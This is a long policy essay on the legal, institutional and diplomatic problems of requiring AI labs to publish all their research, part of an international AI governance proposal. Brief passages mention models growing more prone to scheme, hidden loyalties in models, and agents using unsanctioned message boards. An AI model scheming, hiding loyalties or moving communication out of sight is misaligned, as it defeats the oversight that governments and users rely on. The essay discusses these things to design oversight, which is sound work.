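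Suppose companies ask to withhold 1,000 records a week and a panel can review 100. If records stay closed until the panel rules, a company can keep almost anything secret by asking. If they open automatically after two weeks, instructions for making a virus could become public before anyone reviews them. The panel could, for example, keep biological and security records closed until it rules and open everything else on a deadline. It could also fine companies for frivolous requests and publish a list of what it has withheld, with the reason for each decision and the date it expires.

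The panel would then have to see the records it was ruling on. Plan A bars everyone from viewing the opaque database directly, so if a company claimed that a dataset was full of medical records, nobody could open it to check. Software could search the dataset and report what it contained, or inspectors with security clearances could read a random hundred examples, which would require an exception to Plan A's rule. Inspectors could settle most disputes about the weights without seeing them, by running tests on the model at the campus.

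### See it, talk about it, perhaps ban it

Planned Obsolescence describes the plan's main decision rule. The two countries let each other see all the research, and if one dislikes something the other is doing, they talk about it and may agree to ban it. Nobody has to foresee every dangerous method and define it in a treaty.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that regulators would ban only "egregiously dangerous research directions" and leave companies to solve alignment in their own ways.

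The AI Futures Project's 2031 example describes how two countries might reach a ban. When the Chinese company gets early results in continual learning, Chinese regulators consider the work acceptable, but American regulators and outside risk assessors want to stop it. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The regulators then work out the details. The AI Futures Project expects a practice to be banned everywhere if most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, think it is unsafe.

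One critic replied that this is only half a deal, because agreements usually also limit how countries may settle a dispute, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. Plan A sets no such procedure for the steps between an angry phone call and countries destroying each other's data centers. Plan A's team answered that they had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design. They think that letting countries improvise case by case, with the research in the open, would still be a big improvement on the present. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, much as American and Soviet staff planned the war against Germany together.

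Officials who talk every day would probably settle many small disputes that way, but they would still need to agree on some things before the first hard case.

One question is what counts as evidence. Continual learning had harmed nobody in the example, though it threatened the testing that safety cases rely on. A regulator that has to prove harm will act too late, but requiring companies to prove safety would let it block nearly anything, since scientists have no agreed way to prove it. The critic pointed out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts, who often disagree, would have to identify a dangerous AI method. A narrower test might work better, in which regulators could stop a method if it undermines an assumption in a safety case they have already accepted.

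The two governments would also need a rule for the time before they reach a decision. A competitor can start testing a published method the same afternoon, while two presidents may take months to agree. The agreement could let either government stop large experiments with the method for, say, 30 days while they talk. A government could abuse this to delay a rival's best work, so the agreement might limit each side to a few stops a year.

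By the time a ban on a published method took effect, thousands of engineers might have the code, so removing it from the public database would achieve little. Governments could still forbid the method on research campuses and keep models trained with it off the approved list for inference data centers. That would stop most companies from using the method openly, but not a covert project that had already copied the code. People who understood the method could at least help inspectors recognise it.

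A licensing system would make the decision earlier. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, proposes a regulator that would license AI models and enforce bans on particular high-risk behaviours. It would automatically approve a model that was substantially similar to a licensed one and not significantly more capable. This would save a lot of work, but the regulator would have to notice when a seemingly minor change was significant.

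### The agency and the fish

The commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post who imagined an Indian company's vague paper about a dataset also described how an overworked American AI safety agency might handle it. In this scenario, the Indian regulator, known for leniency, has apparently approved the paper, and academics who suspect that the dataset has made the company's AI smarter start writing to the American agency.

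The agency has 200 employees because it started small and an organisation can't easily more than double in size in a year. It is getting complaints that a European AI is biased, that a Brazilian one is too persuasive, and that a data center in the ocean is harming fish. Fifty of the employees took the job because they were concerned about the fish, and others are defending American companies against unfair complaints from China and India that the companies publish too little.

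The agency opens talks with the Indian regulator. Before the talks make any progress, European companies and two American ones have probably copied the technique. Nothing terrible has happened, so everyone quietly accepts that the Indian company published too little this time, and the companies apply the technique with more computing power and more data.

A month later, researchers examining the models' internal workings report that the models may be becoming more prone to scheme, perhaps because of the new technique. The agency takes another month to call the president and ask him to pressure American companies and other governments. He is busy with a war in the Middle East and has a speech to give. He would also have to convince other leaders that he would go to war over the scheming score, after they had all decided that an earlier rise in a bias score wasn't worth fighting over. Eventually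 the leaders meet and reach an agreement.

In this story the agency doesn't lack information. The academics' first emails were right, but they looked much like all the others. Total research transparency would have helped the academics investigate, but it would also have helped the companies that copied the technique, and those companies had more reason to hurry. The Indian company might not even have broken the rule, because it could have kept the dataset closed.

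More staff would help, but slowly. If the agency doubled in size every year, it would have 1,600 people after three years. The commenter accepts that AI assistants would help too, but doubts they would fix the dysfunction. He also thinks the bureaucracy would slow companies down somewhat, and that regulators' choices would be at least somewhat related to safety. The companies and countries most willing to bend the rules would still have an advantage.

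The best defense of the proposal is that regulators are supposed to ban only the most dangerous research. An agency with that job could ignore complaints about bias and fish, or pass them to somebody else. But it would probably have ignored the Indian dataset as well, since for the first month or more the only evidence was that a chatbot felt a bit smarter. Limiting the agency this way keeps it from being overwhelmed by complaints, but it also means missing dangers that look small at first.

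The commenter would rather control things governments can count, such as chips, chip factories and the machines that make advanced chips. He proposed dismantling this supply chain altogether. One author replied that this was plausibly at least as good as Plan A. His main worry was that a covert project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world that had given up its other chips.

When an agency is short of staff, the outcome can also depend on what happens if it misses a deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal for federal law, a developer could release a model if the government centre evaluating it missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that this would make the evaluation requirement only as strong as the centre's staffing. The institute thinks that, with roughly five frontier labs to assess, a government team could be faster and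 more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If the law instead made developers wait until the evaluation was finished, they would have a reason to lobby for a bigger agency, but the agency could also block a harmless model by failing to evaluate it.

Even a well-staffed agency can explain away what it sees. An essay from Algorism, written with the help of AI systems, observes that in Plan A's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works but regulators defer to the companies, or officials approve a weak safety case because they want it to succeed. The essay proposes a code of conduct for officials, which nobody would enforce. Requiring the agency to answer serious warnings in public by a fixed date would probably do more good, because a critic could then quote the answer if it turned out to be wrong.

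### Appeals and money

An appendix to Plan A suggests that courts might serve as a "backstop" if a regulator does a bad job. Krier calls this a reinvention of judicial review. He also doubts that the Chinese state would let the public see what its regulators are doing and why. If he is right, appeals would be a much weaker check in China.

Appeals would most obviously come from companies whose methods a regulator has banned. Scientists might also want to challenge a decision to allow a method or withhold a record, and a law would have to give them that right. A specialist tribunal could hear such cases faster than an ordinary court, which matters because a new generation of models may appear before a judge has reviewed the case. The tribunal's judges would need permission to see closed records in private. They could not settle a dispute between the United States and China, for which the plan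 offers only negotiation.

The plan gives a price for the monitoring equipment but not a budget for the regulators. Outsiders would pay for their own computing time. An agency of 200 people might cost about $60 million a year, assuming $300,000 each, compared with a few billion dollars for the first hardware. Hiring the staff would be harder than funding them, because the labs want the same experts. Governments could fund the agency from taxes or charge the labs fees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets almost half of its budget from fees on drug companies. Fees are a steadier source of money, but the agency may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Money from the computing permits sold under Plan A could also cover the cost, though in the scenario it goes to citizens. Income from the bandwidth auction could buy computing time for universities.

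### Checking that nothing is missing

Regulators, courts and outside scientists would depend on the record being complete. Monitoring devices and random sampling can check part of it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the verifier can also rerun some of the recorded calculations to see whether the results match.

Random checks find widespread cheating easily. If a company has falsified 1 percent of its records, a verifier who checks 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. If the company has falsified only one record in 10,000, the chance is 3 percent, and the verifier would need to check about 30,000 records to reach 95 percent.

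Employees can report research that checks of a lab's main computers and documents would miss. An engineer may know, for example, that her team tested an idea on office computers or left the important step out of the documentation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which was written for a government-run project, recommends protected channels for employees who disagree and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It would also require reports at regular intervals, whenever training passes a certain amount of computing power, and whenever a worrying capability appears, which would make a missing report easy to notice.

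Rivals can check for omissions by running the published code. If a rival gets a much worse model than the company did, either the closed data made the difference or the company left something out. Inspectors could find out which by running the code with the closed data on the campus. But rivals may make false accusations, and they may stay quiet about an omission they all make.

Penalties have to be large when the chance of detection is small. If a secret method earns a company $100 million a month, hiding it for six months brings in $600 million. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, the company would expect to profit unless the penalty exceeded $6 billion. A government could instead suspend the company from the research campus. That would hurt more than most fines, but a government might hesitate to do it to its own leading AI company.

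### What happened with clinical trials

Medicine has tried compulsory publication, and compliance has been poor. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, normally within a year of the trial's end. In the Lancet study *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due.

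| Results | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 41 percent |
| Reported late | 964 | 23 percent |
| Not reported by September 2019 | 1,523 | 36 percent |

Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials complied much more often than those with few. The same was true in Europe. In 2018, Goldacre and other colleagues checked 7,274 trials under European rules and found that half had reported results, including 68 percent of company trials and 11 percent of trials by other sponsors.

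The American law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any by the time of the Lancet study. The FDA didn't send its first formal notice of non-compliance until April 2021. These figures therefore show the effect of a legal duty with almost no enforcement.

The researchers could count the missing results only because sponsors had to register their trials. AI regulators would need a similar register, and the campus machines could create one by adding every experiment to a public list when it starts. The machines would also save the results automatically, so a team couldn't fall behind just because it was too busy to write them up. Explanations, documentation and work done off the campus would still depend on people, so the trial figures are a more realistic guide to compliance for those.

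Drug companies' better record may not carry over to AI companies, because drug companies can rely on patents to protect what they publish and AI companies mostly can't. A drug trial also has a planned end and a main outcome measure that the sponsor names in advance. A team training a model may change its goal every week, so an outsider can't easily tell a late result from an abandoned idea.

On the other hand, AI regulators would have a stronger way to enforce the rule. A research campus could refuse to start a company's next training run until the records of the last one were complete, whereas a university that ignores the deadline for one trial can usually start the next one anyway.

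## Trade secrets, compelled speech and agreement between states

A government would have to make publication compulsory before a campus could turn away a lab with incomplete records. In the United States this would probably take an act of Congress, because federal officials commit a crime if they reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The labs could then challenge the act in court. A treaty with China wouldn't protect the act, because the Constitution overrides treaties.

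### Whether the government would have to pay

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and whose owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Many of a lab's unpublished training methods would qualify. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment, and the main precedent on how this applies to trade secrets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

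Monsanto, a chemical company, needed approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell its pesticides, so it gave the agency test data on them. Monsanto later sued over legal provisions that let the EPA disclose such data and use it to assess other companies' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on what it had reason to expect when it submitted the data.

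| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided at the time | Would disclosure require payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No explicit promise of confidentiality | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | The company could mark data as trade secrets, and the EPA could not disclose them | Yes, if disclosure destroyed their value |
| After 30 September 1978 | Congress had set out how the EPA would use and disclose the data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms when it applied |

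In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company*, O'Connor (1984) dissented in part, because she would have protected the oldest data too. The Court refused to block disclosure in advance, since Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. An AI lab with a good claim might therefore be compensated for its secrets but unable to prevent their disclosure.

Suppose Congress passes a publication law in January 2028. A lab that discovers a training method in 2030 would have known that it had to publish, so its claim to compensation would be weak. Its claim for a method it discovered in 2026 would be much stronger. That claim is arguably stronger than Monsanto's claim for its oldest data, because Monsanto chose to give its data to the government and the lab did not. Labs could also cite the trade secret protections in California's SB 53 to argue that they had reason to expect secrecy.

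Congress could exempt everything the labs discovered before 2028, but a training program written in 2030 will contain methods from 2026, and anyone who read the code would learn them. Congress would have to pay for those methods, let labs redact them, or wait until they were obsolete. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate in MIRI's draft agreement, a lab that used only its old ones would need 81 times as much computing power as its competitors after four years, so waiting that long might remove most of the cost.

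The compensation is hard to estimate. If a lab were worth $1 trillion and its old secrets made up 5 percent of that, the government would owe it $50 billion. Officials could argue for less by citing the evidence that computing power explains most of the difference in performance between leading models. The lab would have to show how much its methods were worth to it, and by then the court could compare them with its competitors' published methods.

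Even for new research, a lab could argue that it never agreed to the bargain Monsanto accepted. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin farmers, the Supreme Court said that selling ordinary produce isn't a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return, and it contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A lab would say that training a model on its own chips is ordinary business, like growing raisins, while the government would say that a frontier model is closer to a pesticide. The government's argument would be stronger if it already licensed research data centers because of the danger.

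The pesticide law required much less disclosure, though. It generally protected manufacturing processes and barred the EPA from knowingly giving companies' data to foreign pesticide producers. Total research transparency would publish the AI industry's equivalent of manufacturing processes, and foreign competitors could read everything.

Lower courts have disagreed about whether a state may publish trade secrets in the public interest. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld an Oregon law that lets the state publish drug companies' trade secrets if this serves the public interest. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from Part of the Appeal, attributes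 the drug companies' defeat largely to their decision to attack the whole law, which required them to show that every possible disclosure was unconstitutional. Oregon hadn't yet disclosed any secrets. If a state was about to publish a particular method, the lab that owned it could challenge that disclosure alone.

The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court in February to review the Oregon decision. It argued that under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a drug company could never claim compensation for a published secret. If the Supreme Court adopted the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a law requiring AI labs to publish their research would cost the government much less in compensation.

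### xAI's case against California

Courts are already considering a much milder disclosure law for AI. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the training data for models released since 2022, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without payment, forced it to speak and was too vague. xAI still posted a brief summary the next day.

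OpenAI and Anthropic complied without suing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes their summaries as general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable. Sokhansanj also notes that applying the law to older models could strengthen a claim for compensation.

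In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied on generalities. The company hadn't claimed, for example, that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on its free speech claim, but that wasn't enough to suspend the law. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he did not rule the law constitutional.

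xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, took California's side in a July brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the public needs to know more about these systems. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Its judges seemed sceptical of xAI's argument and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They don't appear to have ruled yet.

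A victory for California would be of limited help to defenders of total research transparency, because a lab that had to publish its training code could avoid xAI's mistake by giving the judge the code and explaining which parts its competitors lacked.

The free-speech claim would also change. Bernal treated the data summary as commercial speech because it helps customers compare products, but the log of a failed experiment on a model that will never be sold doesn't help them do that. For commercial speech, the government has to show that a law directly serves a substantial public interest and doesn't go much further than necessary. If a court decided that the log wasn't commercial speech, the government would need a compelling reason and would have to use the least restrictive means available.

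Preventing a catastrophe is a compelling reason to require total transparency, but the lab would reply that filtered transparency could prevent one too. The government would then have to show that outside scientists catch dangers that auditors miss. METR's account of what it couldn't ask would be useful evidence, but it comes from one evaluator that had much less access than Plan A's auditors would have.

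The Ninth Circuit's climate decision of 9 November suggests that the kind of information also matters. California wanted large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions and assessments of how climate change might hurt them financially. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the court let the state require emissions figures for a company's own operations and purchased energy but blocked the requirements for supply-chain emissions and financial-risk assessments.

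Code and loss curves resemble the emissions figures because they are factual records of what a company did, while a safety case is closer to a risk assessment. A law that required only safety cases might therefore provoke less opposition from the labs but be harder to defend against a free-speech challenge. The comparison is loose, because buyers have an interest in knowing whether a product is safe.

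The way the records become public could matter too. In PhRMA's account of the Oregon decision, the Ninth Circuit applied its more lenient test to information that companies report to the government about specific products. Plan A's campus machines would send records to databases under government supervision, so a lawyer could describe this as reporting to a regulator. That argument might not work for research that never leads to a product.

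A ban on labs publishing their research would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. The reader who proposed criminal penalties for spreading AI methods compared the penalties to existing controls on radar and nuclear weapons. But American courts held in the 1990s that encryption source code could be protected speech, and most AI methods are much less closely tied to weapons than a warhead design is.

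### Export controls and European law

The main US export regulations don't cover unclassified technology or software that its owner has made freely available to the public. A researcher can put a training method online without a licence, even though people in China will read it, but she may need one if she instead sends it privately to a Chinese company.

The United States put Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, on its list of restricted organisations in January 2025. An American lab now needs a licence to send Zhipu unpublished training code. Under total research transparency, that code would be on a public website, and Zhipu could download it without anyone breaking the export rules.

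Today, the labs' own secrecy keeps most of this knowledge from China. Ordinary training code often needs no export licence unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. Export controls matter more for information about making advanced chips. Software that a lab designs together with its chips could contain some of this information, so publishing the software could reveal what the government has spent years trying to keep from Chinese chipmakers.

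In practice, the US government would have to choose between requiring labs to publish a method and controlling its export. Congress could require licences even for published AI research, but that rule would be nearly impossible to enforce once the files were online. It could also classify particular methods, but that would create another exception to the publication rule.

Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to China. People on the research campus could read records in the internal database before they were added to the public one, so those records might not yet count as published. Chinese auditors would need a licence or a special exemption to do their job. China would also have to adjust its own rules, since in 2020 it began restricting exports of some recommendation algorithms, the kind TikTok uses to choose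 videos.

The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive protects trade secrets against theft and unauthorised disclosure but lets governments require publication in the public interest. The AI Act requires officials who read companies' documents to keep them confidential, so the EU would have to amend that law or write a separate publication rule. Companies could still argue in court that the rule restricted their property and business rights more than its purpose justified, which would again raise the question of whether auditors would be enough.

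### What labs and governments would give up

The authors expect the leading AI companies and large parts of the US executive branch to oppose total research transparency. No frontier lab or national government appears to have endorsed it as of December 2026. The laws that Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for would let them keep their methods private.

A leading lab would lose whatever advantage its methods gave it, but keep its chips, customers and weights. It would also see what its competitors were doing, and could stop worrying that one of them had a secret breakthrough. That visibility is worth more to a lab that expects to lose its lead than to one that thinks it will stay ahead. A lab that leads because it has more chips would give up less than one that leads with fewer chips because it has better methods.

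Labs that are behind would get their competitors' methods for free, so they have more reason to support the rule. But many of those methods work best with a lot of chips, which a small lab doesn't have. The rule could hurt a small company whose only advantage is an unusually efficient method more than it hurts the leader, because bigger companies could then make anything the small company sells. Developers that already publish their weights and research papers would have less to lose.

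The United States would give up a large part of its lead. Planned Obsolescence adds that Plan A would also restrict the use of chips, which would probably shrink America's other main advantage. In return, American officials would see Chinese research and have better evidence about their own companies. They would gain most if they believed that continuing the race was likely to end in disaster.

China would get American methods immediately and would no longer have to fear that an American lab was secretly about to reach superintelligence. But it would have to admit American auditors to its data centers and let foreigners and its own citizens read its companies' research. A government that controls information closely might find that harder to accept than slowing AI development.

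The value of American methods to China also affects how Washington sees the deal. Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that Beijing would find out what American labs were doing anyway. If he was right, the United States would lose little by publishing, but China would also have little reason to join. If the labs can keep their secrets, publication offers China a lot, at an equal loss to the United States. The case for the deal therefore has to rest mainly on the slowdown, which both governments could value.

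### Whether China would agree and keep its word

The authors argue that China has reason to participate because its present situation is terrible. They expect that if the United States stays ahead while AI becomes much more capable, Chinese leaders will realise that China is losing a race with enormous consequences and will prefer a deal that slows everyone down.

One reader replied that China has options besides negotiation, such as building more chips, stealing more secrets or waiting for American politics to change. The reader thought that getting China to agree would be among the greatest diplomatic achievements in history, and that the plan treated it as an afterthought. The reader wanted more attention to present-day geopolitics and less speculation about future AI.

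Timing is also a problem. China has most reason to accept a deal when it is far behind, but that is also when American officials have most reason to think they can win. A deal becomes more likely if both governments see the AI itself as the danger, and there are some signs of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic's Jack Clark said were similar to his company's.

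Carnegie nonetheless considers a grand bargain that ends the AI rivalry neither realistic nor desirable. It recommends talks limited to the most extreme risks, such as misuse that neither government can contain alone. In such talks, the two governments could share tests for biological weapons risk without opening their labs.

Another reader doubted that companies and states would accept the rule without much deeper international cooperation. He thought AI companies would use their influence over governments to delay, evade and spread doubt, and compared this to the decades it took to establish beyond dispute that smoking causes cancer. He would concentrate on controlling computing power and let companies and states keep some of their methods as bargaining chips.

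Critics also question whether the deal would last. A reader responding to a critique by Forethought, an AI research organisation, wrote that anyone who thought such arrangements had even a remote chance of working was ignoring a long history of failed international coordination. Another praised the critique for pointing out that the plan would strengthen China, and asked how to design a deal that preserved the current balance of power.

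The two countries' concessions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. If China left the agreement after a year, it could resume fast development immediately and keep everything it had read. The United States could do the same, but if it had been ahead when publication began, it would have given away more than it received and couldn't take back what it had published.

The order of events in Plan A reduces this risk. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries first declare their chips and pause training. Total research transparency begins only after long negotiations, when training resumes. The United States wouldn't have to publish until inspectors had begun checking Chinese data centers. But the summary warns that a longer pause gives a covert project more time to build superintelligence, so the negotiators couldn't delay publication forever while they looked for hidden chips.

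The authors reply that a renewed race would at least be easier to manage, because the two countries would have inspectors, shared evidence and experience of slowing down together. That seems right if the countries fall out over one training method. These would help less if war broke out over Taiwan and both governments expelled the inspectors.

### Ways to start smaller

If all frontier labs began publishing on the same day, the rule would keep all its intended benefits, and no lab could copy its competitors while hiding its own work. But a simultaneous start requires more advance agreement than the alternatives. Labs probably couldn't make their own pact instead of waiting for governments to agree, because competition authorities might treat a promise between competitors to do less research as illegal collusion. A government could remove that risk by requiring labs to publish.

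The United States could instead adopt the rule before other countries do. Americans would learn how their labs trained their models, and courts and outside scientists would have better evidence. It would be harder to conceal loyalties in American models. American labs would also have less reason to race each other, though they would still worry about Chinese labs.

Suppose four American labs and one Chinese lab each make ten different discoveries a year. If only the American labs publish, each of them can use 40 discoveries and the Chinese lab can use 50. The American labs might still be ahead because they have more chips, but the imbalance would give them a strong argument for repealing the law. The EU could require publication from any company that sells models in Europe, though a company with valuable secrets might leave the market instead.

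A delay would make the rule easier to accept. Labs might publish their research after a year at first, then after six months, three months and finally immediately. But most of the effect on the race would come at the end of this timetable. In the earlier example, a $300 million project earns $100 million for each month of exclusive use, so a year's delay leaves a $900 million profit. Exclusive use would no longer cover the project's cost only once the delay fell below three months.

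Late publication would help investigators more than it would prevent accidents. With a six-month delay, the first logs of OpenAI's agents using unsanctioned message boards would have become public in November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. People could still have used them to check OpenAI's account or to look for the origin of a hidden loyalty in a model already in use.

The governments could shorten the delay only as verification improved. For example, they might cut it from a year to six months once each side could account for nearly all of the other's chips, and remove it once inspectors had also monitored the chip factories for a year. The United States would give up its lead gradually and could stop if China refused inspections. Labs would lobby to keep the delay at six months, but the Human Genome Project moved from a six-month delay to rapid release when its funders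 insisted.

Publishing only safety findings would protect most of the labs' commercial secrets and fit the narrow talks that Carnegie recommends. Outside scientists could check tests for deception, and labs could learn from each other's accidents. But the rule would do little to weaken the race, since labs could still keep secret the methods that make their models more capable. Outsiders would also depend on somebody's judgment of what is relevant to safety, much as METR did when it had to justify each question.

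Some research is both safety work and commercially valuable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer, came partly from researchers working on AI safety. It also made chatbots far more useful and helped create the market the labs now compete in. A lab that developed a similar method today would have good reason to classify it as a trade secret.

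Congress could combine these routes by requiring labs to publish safety findings immediately and everything else after a long delay. Even if the delay were initially set at five years, passing the law early would make later publication cheaper, because labs would have notice that any method they discovered from then on would eventually become public.
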